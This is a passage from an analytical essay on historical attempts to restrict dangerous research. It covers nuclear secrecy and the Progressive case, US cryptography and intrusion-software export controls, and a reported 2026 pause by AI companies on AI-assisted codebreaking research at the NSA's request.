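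*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much harder to believe. It translates captured German reports and recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity, but it contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any graphite that Fermi's group considered. So Bothe was right that it was useless, although he wrongly blamed the carbon. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle found the boron about three months later. A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was also very short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because the steel industry needed it.

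The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and obtaining the highest wartime priority for their orders. Fermi's 1940 figure was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think this was a lucky result of errors in his method. The figure also matched one that Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, had already predicted from theory.

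Publishing Fermi's number might therefore have led the Germans to suspect that their graphite was impure a few months before Hanle did, but they would still have had no pure coke. Turner's paper may have been the more valuable secret because it described a new route to a bomb, but the Berkeley physicists had already published the first step of that route.

### What Flerov worked out

Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* printed their report in 1940. No response came from America. Ptak, a bookseller who has written about the paper, quotes a claim that this silence helped convince the Soviets that secret work was going on. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that nuclear articles had vanished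 from recent foreign journals and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build a bomb.

The physicists did little to hide that they had stopped publishing. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little unclassified research remained. Breit's committee had assessed the risk of each paper separately, but Flerov learned something from the absence of all of them. The physicists whose papers were withheld could have made the gap less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work.

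Flerov's letter was only one influence on Stalin, who also had intelligence reports about the British and American project. The programme he started in late 1942 and early 1943 was small, and its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, later complained to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that the state of the work was still completely unsatisfactory.

Open publication had also helped the Soviets. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military work on atomic energy more than a year before Flerov, citing recent papers mostly published abroad. Soviet physicists learned from those papers how a chain reaction might work. They could infer from the later silence only that somebody was taking the idea seriously, which was useful to know but much less help in building anything. So the secrecy did give the Soviets some information, but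 it probably did not backfire.

### Information that is secret from birth

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Quist reports that this policy delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost caused a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators could not find a clear line between the two. In early 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), a review of a book by the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, leaked the story while a congressional committee was working on the law. Wilson writes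 that the strict rules that followed might never have existed without the leak.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Other information becomes a state secret only when an official classifies it. Under what is called the born-secret doctrine, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Officials read the Act as applying even to private citizens who have never seen a government document. Under that reading, a physicist working alone at home could break the law by telling a colleague about an idea.

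For three decades officials enforced the doctrine by asking people not to publish sensitive information. In 1950 they asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The magazine that refused such a request in 1979 became famous, but few people outside the field remember the 1950 case.

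### The *Progressive* case

*The Progressive* was a political monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few college science courses, to write about nuclear secrecy. They wanted to show that secrecy did not stop foreign governments and mainly kept Americans from debating the arms race. Morland spent six months reading, visiting weapons factories and museums, and interviewing officials and scientists. His sources included an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. From these he pieced together a description of how a hydrogen bomb works.

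*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) is a first-hand account by four physicists whom the magazine had asked to check a draft of the article. They found serious errors and none of the quantities a designer would need, and thought a country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars. Most saw no harm in the article, but one feared that it might take away some of the bomb's mystique and prompt a government to start research it would not otherwise have begun.

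A political scientist who had seen the draft passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

On March 26, 1979, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, barred *The Progressive* from publishing the disputed passages in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. His main reason was what he called the disparity of risk. A mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas a mistaken ruling against the magazine would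 seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors.

Warren's argument from irreversible harm is weak because he compared the two outcomes without estimating how likely publication was to cause the worse one. He remarked that a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry, which suggests the probability was low. If probability is ignored, the same argument could justify banning almost any article about nuclear weapons.

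The lawsuit then made more information public than it kept secret. Affidavits filed for the government revealed that Morland's description was essentially correct, which DeVolpi and colleagues say nobody could have worked out from public sources. When they complained about this in a letter to a senator, the Department of Energy classified the letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to see what he could find in public libraries. Two weapons reports also turned out to have been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years because officials had declassified them by mistake.

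The magazine asked the court to lift the ban. Warren (1979) refused on June 15, in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He held that an official's mistake did not put a secret in the public domain, and that the newspaper articles were speculative and incomplete.

The case against *The Progressive* ended because of Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. As a hobby, he had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified. Hansen described his own design in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter and obtained a court order to stop the Berkeley student newspaper from printing it, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on September 16, 1979. The government then dropped the case, saying that the secret was out.

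The government's attempt to suppress Morland's material drew more readers to it, a clear case of the Streisand effect, but the government's affidavits mattered more. DeVolpi and colleagues judged that the material was practically worthless to another country without official confirmation, and the affidavits provided that confirmation. The ban backfired if any weapons programme benefited, but nobody knows whether one did.

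### Why no court settled the question

A federal appeals court had heard the case only days before Hansen's letter appeared, but it never ruled because the government withdrew its case. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, points out that Warren had not expressly addressed the born-secret doctrine either. He had held only that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad. A law review article reprinted in the report argues that Congress seems to have had the government's own data in mind, and that applying the rules to private ideas would almost certainly violate the constitutional right to free speech.

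The Department of Energy nevertheless told the committee that the doctrine was vital and that the Act had been effective, since judges had enforced it even though the articles came out. Dropping the case preserved the doctrine, which a defeat on appeal could have ended. The government's suit against the Berkeley newspaper also lapsed, because Hansen's letter was already in print. Because the doctrine survived, people who want to prohibit superintelligence can propose it as a model for controlling AI research.

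### Controlling ideas or controlling materials

Wilson writes that after the war J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, wanted controls to focus more on nuclear materials than on knowledge in documents.

The history of graphite supports him, because German physicists understood fairly well what they needed but could not get it. The slow spread of the hydrogen bomb also supports him. Warren noted that only five countries had one some 26 years after the first American bomb, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to obtain. But the number would have been just as small if money and industry were the main obstacles. A country also needs a reason to want the weapon, and DeVolpi and colleagues thought ordinary atomic bombs were already more than destructive enough for most small states.

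American policy moved partly in Oppenheimer's direction. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed the government to share reactor technology with friendly countries and rely on safeguards to keep them from diverting material to weapons. Quist notes that the government accepted some risk that these countries would use the reactors to make bombs anyway.

Some ideas, however, are about how to make the materials, so restricting those ideas also helps control the materials. In the late 1960s officials asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four complied. In 2001 the energy secretary declared privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers to be Restricted Data. The case for secrecy is stronger for these methods than for Morland's article, because an easier way to enrich uranium would make the material harder to control.

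## Controls on cryptography and intrusion software, 1975 to 2017

Cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, requires no scarce material like enriched uranium that a government could control. Anyone who understands a cipher can write it as a computer program, and copying the program costs nothing. The US government still spent decades trying to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands. In the 1970s it tried to restrain researchers, with little success. Its export limits on companies worked better and lasted until 2000, but they left weaknesses in internet software that people were still finding in 2015.

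### The end of a monopoly

After the Second World War, most American research on cryptography took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. Banks and computer companies later began to need encryption too. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that civilian offices could share. The bureau proposed a version of IBM's entry as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1975 and adopted it in 1977.

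A cipher's key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper who lacks the key can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the work. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA wanted IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made this search about 65,000 times (2^16) faster. The NSA and IBM compromised on 56. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened DES against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about.

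In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for instance by courier. With public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it, so strangers can communicate securely over a tapped line.

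A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed RSA, a practical system that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. About 7,000 people wrote to request the technical report. The NSA had reviewed the grant proposal that helped pay for RSA and let it through because the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal history. Officials can't easily use grant reviews to forbid a discovery, because the applicants have not yet made it when they apply.

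### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He claimed that articles on encryption fell under the export rules for weapons, so the society and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

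Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but warned Hellman that the university could not keep him out of jail if he lost in court. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig had planned to present their own papers, but on the lawyer's advice they stood silently on stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action.

The US government had a firmer legal basis for controlling patents. A 1951 law lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device in 1978. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the order carried a threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and that Davida was not told the reasons for it, how long it would last or how he could appeal.

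Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The NSA's specialists were divided over it, according to an official account quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Two directorates saw no need for secrecy, and a senior official said it was too late because so many similar systems were already public. The operations directorate disagreed. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director the same week Meyer wrote his letter, chose to "err on the side of national security". After protests and newspaper coverage, the government lifted both orders within months.

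A declassified NSA history describes the options that senior staff gave Inman that winter. One group wanted to do nothing, because it thought any public discussion would make other countries, especially poorer ones, think about their own ciphers and buy better equipment. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and here codebreakers used it as an argument against a ban.

### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

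Inman first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could suppress sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms for anyone who disobeyed. Congress never seriously considered the bill, and President Carter's administration wanted to reduce military control over civilian technology.

Inman also visited Berkeley, where he and a room of hostile professors talked past each other for an hour. The discussion improved after the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by any NSA director. He said the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information seriously endangered the national interest, and he asked for talks with researchers. Like the 2026 request to AI companies to pause work on codebreaking, his appeal depended largely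 on goodwill.

The American Council on Education, a university association, set up a nine-member study group. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because none of its members had sought a security clearance and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for a second opinion. The NSA's director would choose two of the members and the president's science adviser the other three. The author could ignore the committee's opinion too. Hellman supported the plan. Only Davida dissented, because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

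By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two. Wallerstein says everyone involved was satisfied with how they resolved both. In 1989 a spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of submissions. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that the review had not discouraged research in the long run.

So the review burdened researchers very little. It is harder to tell whether it protected anything, because the NSA could not stop authors who refused to take part from publishing. The agency also worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do great damage. It found it hard to give guidance without revealing secrets, and when Hellman once asked its staff which topics to avoid, they would not tell him.

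In 1989 one of the NSA's requests backfired. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption in software. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, though the agency had no record of reviewing it. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world in protest. Merkle objected to the release.

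The system worked as well as it did because the field was tiny. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year, all of which the NSA had the expertise to understand. Few other sciences are like that, and cryptography did not stay that way for long. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the review "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for encryption multiplied. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, so it may have remained formally in place after the field outgrew it.

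### Export controls in the 1990s

American law treated encryption as a munition. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), this meant a company needed a separate licence, naming the final customer, for each sale abroad. Getting a licence could take months, and officials could refuse one even if the buyer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere.

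The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for Americans cost extra and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau think officials came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

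In 1992 the government agreed to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month, but the agreement was still a real concession by the NSA. The agency's equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, so weak encryption on even a few per cent of the world's traffic would have made that selection harder.

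The following year the White House offered the Clipper chip, which gave telephones strong encryption with an 80-bit key but let the police decrypt calls. *Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure* describes how two government agencies would each hold half of a second key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the plan. It still adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in 1994, but hardly anyone bought it.

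Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not try to stop the book, although it still claimed the power to control the same text on a disk.

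Daniel Bernstein, who had designed an encryption algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He argued that publishing source code electronically was speech, and that the government could not require a licence for it. A district court agreed, and so did a federal appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued new export rules first, and the court declared the case moot. The government thus avoided a ruling that might have ended its powers, as it had in the *Progressive* case.

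By then the policy was collapsing. In 1996, a National Research Council panel that included many former officials had concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. In 1998 the government allowed freer export of 56-bit products, but customers already wanted 128-bit encryption. In September 1999, as a bill to loosen the rules headed to the House floor, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would relax the controls. From January 2000, companies could export most retail products of any key length after a single review.

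Online shopping had created a demand for encryption that politicians couldn't ignore. Open-source software made the rules harder to enforce, because foreign programmers could add encryption to American programs exported without it. The Pentagon wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would make that software secure enough only if they could also sell it abroad. Landau (2014) writes in *Under the Radar* that from the mid-1990s the NSA moved from delaying civilian encryption to helping companies protect their networks, and that it supported looser export rules.

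### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Browsers and web servers of the 1990s had to work with both American and exported software, so programmers included weak "export-grade" encryption options alongside the strong ones. Exported software no longer needed the weak options after 2000, but many programs kept them so that old machines could still connect.

In March 2015 researchers announced a weakness called FREAK. An attacker who controlled the network between a browser and a website could trick them into using a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit, and could by then break that key in hours on rented computers. RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys to give the same protection. More than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade keys, including the server for the NSA's public website. Two months later another team announced Logjam,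 a similar weakness in the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

Software makers removed the old options, and neither weakness is known to have led to a major theft. The export rules were only partly to blame, since FREAK also depended on programming errors and companies had had 15 years to delete the weak code. But Bernstein accuses the NSA of causing decades of security failures by building a market for 40-bit and 512-bit products, according to Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

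This damage was a side effect of the controls rather than a backfire, because the government wanted to stop foreigners from using encryption that the NSA could not break, and export-grade software did not give them such encryption. But the NSA was also supposed to protect American communications, and weak civilian encryption made that harder. In the early 1970s, a government study had found that the Soviet Union was learning a great deal by listening to American companies' telephone calls. A later report for the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, suggested that insecure civilian networks might become a growing threat to national security.

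### How much time the controls bought

Intelligence agencies had good reasons to want delay. As long as a foreign government used a weak cipher, the NSA could read its messages. American cipher machines also stayed in service for decades, so published research could shorten their useful life.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, concede that the controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they lasted. Inman's recollection also gives the agencies some support. He told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments and others encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had feared. But he said this was because few people outside governments wanted the good systems that were available.

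What happened after 2000 suggests that he was largely right. Although the export rules were mostly gone, Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010, and Landau writes that Yahoo and Microsoft waited until the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Indifference can evidently delay encryption for a decade even without legal restrictions. The controls also did not keep encryption from people who looked for it. The NSA history cites a March 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products, developed and distributed in 33 countries.

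The controls probably mattered most for people who never thought about encryption but would have used it if it had come with their software. As with China's firewall, a small obstacle was enough to stop them. This may have helped the NSA a good deal, because careless users include officials and soldiers, but how much it helped remains secret. Inman later said that he would now be more interested in how quickly companies could provide good encryption, and mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet.

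### The control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a list of sensitive exports, which each country controls under its own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the list. European companies such as Hacking Team had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the members wanted to restrict that trade. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls this the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software, although the same group had already agreed on limits for encryption software in 1998.

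The definition of intrusion software covered software specially designed to escape detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or changed data, or made a program run instructions from outside. This describes spyware, but also the small programs that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The negotiators had tried to avoid this problem by controlling only the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, rather than the software itself.

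In export law, "technology" includes information, so a researcher in Texas who explained a new flaw to a software maker in Germany might need a licence, as might a company that discussed an attack with its own staff abroad. Waiting for permission to describe a flaw is dangerous because attackers may already be using it. The rule could also cover commercial tools that companies use to test their own defences.

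Objections grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Because of the legal difficulties, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers win prizes for finding product flaws, which the makers then fix. The United States put its rule on hold and went back to renegotiate with the other members.

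In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on tools by replacing the broad word "operation" with "command and control". Security researchers had helped the American delegation with the wording. The members kept the same definition of intrusion software, so they solved much of the problem by protecting particular activities instead of finding a technical distinction between attack and defence.

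The control restricted the spyware trade less than its supporters had hoped, because governments could still license exports. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export licence in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's files had revealed its customers.

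## The 2026 pause on AI codebreaking research

By 2000 the NSA had mostly stopped trying to prevent the spread of strong encryption. In 2026 AI companies discovered that some of the encryption now in use is weaker than the public had believed, and the agency reportedly asked them to stop looking for more weaknesses. Unlike the export rules of the 1990s, which limited the sale of encryption, this request was aimed at research into breaking it.

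### The events, and who vouches for them

Private talks between the Trump administration and the companies began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

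Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of December 6, attributes the dates of the pauses to two unnamed people. They said that Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October.

On November 30, *The Information* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solution might break cryptography. He feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to passages quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused because the NSA asked them to.

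Rumours had been spreading for weeks by then. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) links them partly to AI's recent successes in mathematics, including on the Riemann hypothesis. In late November, several leading cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise people who find a weakness on how to disclose it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the group, wrote that some of the rumours were exaggerated and others wrong.

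On December 2 the NSA told the owners and suppliers of classified and military systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if built, could break RSA and most other public-key systems. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency and two other government offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, eight large technology companies endorsed the call to migrate.

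Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they had made at least some of the discoveries. Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement doesn't mention a pause or a request for one.

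Reuters' sources also described rules the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. Companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

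The government and the companies have publicly confirmed the weaknesses, the restricted access and the new safeguards. Reports of the pauses, the NSA's request and the draft rules come from unnamed sources. The pauses are probably real, since four news organisations published compatible accounts, although some may have used the same sources.

The pauses may not have been complete. Anthropic published new attacks on one branch of cryptography on November 30, weeks into its reported pause, though it may have finished that work earlier. The joint statement also says, in the present tense, that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so some research may have continued.

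It is also unclear how freely the companies agreed. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Companies may find it hard to refuse a government request when they need the government's goodwill to release their next product.

### Why nobody could simply fix the problem

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, waits for an update and then publishes. This works because the program departs from its design and the maker can correct the error. The 2026 weaknesses are in the mathematics of the design itself, so everyone who uses the affected method has to replace or strengthen it.

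Neither the government nor the companies named the method. Most outside guesses point to elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of public-key systems with much shorter keys than RSA. It protects most web connections and bitcoin. The best publicly known attack on a well-chosen curve with an N-bit key takes roughly 2^(N/2) steps. A 256-bit key therefore gives "128 bits of security", meaning breaking it takes about as much work as trying every 128-bit key of an ideal cipher.

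Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on speculation, without naming a source, that a new algorithm needs only about 2^(N/3) steps. A 256-bit key would then give about 85 bits of security, and an attacker would need several trillion times less work than before. Cook, a mathematical consultant, puts the energy cost of breaking one key at very roughly $100 million, with estimates ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. That would fit the official description of a threat that is not immediate and widespread, because almost nobody except a few governments could pay this.

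If the rumour is right, longer keys would help for a while. A 384-bit curve would still give 128 bits of security, which is what people had expected from a 256-bit curve. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) treats such curves only as a stopgap, since attacks improve and quantum computers may arrive anyway.

The lasting replacement already exists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards in the United States, has approved post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys (ML-KEM) and for digital signatures (ML-DSA). Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported do not affect these standards.

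Installing the replacement is slow, however. An organisation must first find out where it uses the old methods, including in equipment that nobody can update. Two computers can protect a conversation as soon as both support ML-KEM. Signatures are harder because, as Valsorda explains, a system remains open to forgery as long as it trusts any vulnerable key. Google plans that from March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser will no longer trust one common type of elliptic-curve key from the authorities that vouch for websites. An executive order brought forward the deadline for federal agencies to finish the whole move from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

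An organisation that changes its encryption protects only the messages it sends afterwards. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and anyone who has recorded older messages can read them once they have the attack.

This is a good reason to keep the attack secret, because many recorded messages will no longer matter in five years. It is also a reason to warn people early. The government knew of the companies' progress from the summer, but the public warning came only in December. Meanwhile, organisations kept sending messages that someone may be storing. VandeHei writes that the warning still came sooner than the companies had expected.

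### The arguments over who may look for weaknesses

Some intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would steal the companies' work. Copying a finished algorithm is far easier than discovering it, and the companies are responsible for their own security. The pause limits what could be stolen from them, because they can't lose attacks they haven't developed. The restricted access matters more for the findings they already had, which the pause doesn't protect.

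The fear of theft also matters less if Chinese laboratories can soon find the same weaknesses themselves. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If American models became good enough over the summer, comparable Chinese models might have been ready by late autumn. The gap may be larger, because the American discoveries came from unreleased models, and a Chinese laboratory would still need to look in the right place. Even so, a lead of several months is short compared with a migration that takes years.

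OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast released on December 6. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He considered encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. This is an argument for letting the government decide, and a pause could still be the wrong decision. Having a single decision-maker removes the unilateralist's curse among American companies, because no one optimistic laboratory can go ahead alone, but it does not do so for laboratories abroad.

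The NSA is an awkward choice of decision-maker because it reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it may prefer to exploit a weakness before warning anyone. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in control at the agency (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

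*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives an example of this distrust. The NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating the random numbers behind cryptographic keys. After the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards, and NIST withdrew the method. If the NSA saw every important attack first, it would learn of each weakness before the people who depend on the encryption.

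In December 2026, though, the NSA acted more like a defender. It told everyone to move quickly to something stronger, which an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had no reason to do. It even dropped its long-standing objection to hybrid systems, which combine an old method with a post-quantum one, because hybrids are the most widely available replacement. Valsorda called this commendable.

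A pause combines two decisions that Goldwasser wants to separate, delaying the disclosure of attacks and slowing the search for them. She thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing an attack on a system in use, and may need to wait while others assess it and prepare defences. But in her view, the search is what makes a system trustworthy, and AI lets researchers do it more thoroughly.

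Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Such products generally rely on lattice cryptography, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in it. That interest matters when weighing her article's reassurances about lattices, but it is harder to see how her company would profit from ending a pause on research that might weaken its own products.

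Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her in their joint statement to support the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the reports are right, both companies had already slowed such research when they wrote the statement. They may have meant it as a polite objection to the NSA's request.

Soghoian raised a more basic objection. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The NSA lost its near-monopoly on cryptography to a few dozen academics in the 1970s. Unlike mathematics done by hand, AI codebreaking today needs strong models and a great deal of computing power, which few people have. That may make a temporary lead possible, but a lasting monopoly is unlikely.

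### What the warning gave away

Valsorda published his reading of the NSA's advisory on the day it appeared. In it, the agency credited AI companies and did not mention any progress in building quantum computers, so he concluded that the attack ran on ordinary machines. The agency told organisations to look for several methods, including every elliptic curve except two long ones, P-384 and P-521. This pointed to the 256-bit curves that most of the internet uses, such as P-256 and Curve25519. RSA was not on the list, and the agency allowed RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. Valsorda judged that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

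Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and long RSA keys, so a new advisory would have included the same choices whether or not anyone had found an attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly noted that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier.

But more clues followed. On December 3 the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense of being weaker than promised. Chrome announced its plan to distrust P-256 keys the same day. By December 5 Cook was discussing a specific exponent. Within three days, the public had gone from an official warning about "some cryptographic systems" to a fairly precise guess about which system was weakened and by how much.

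The guess could be wrong. If it is right, competitors have learned that a shortcut exists for a problem on which mathematicians, at least for well-chosen curves, had made little progress since the 1980s. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. The laboratory most likely to benefit has strong models and plenty of computing power but had not thought the search worth the expense.

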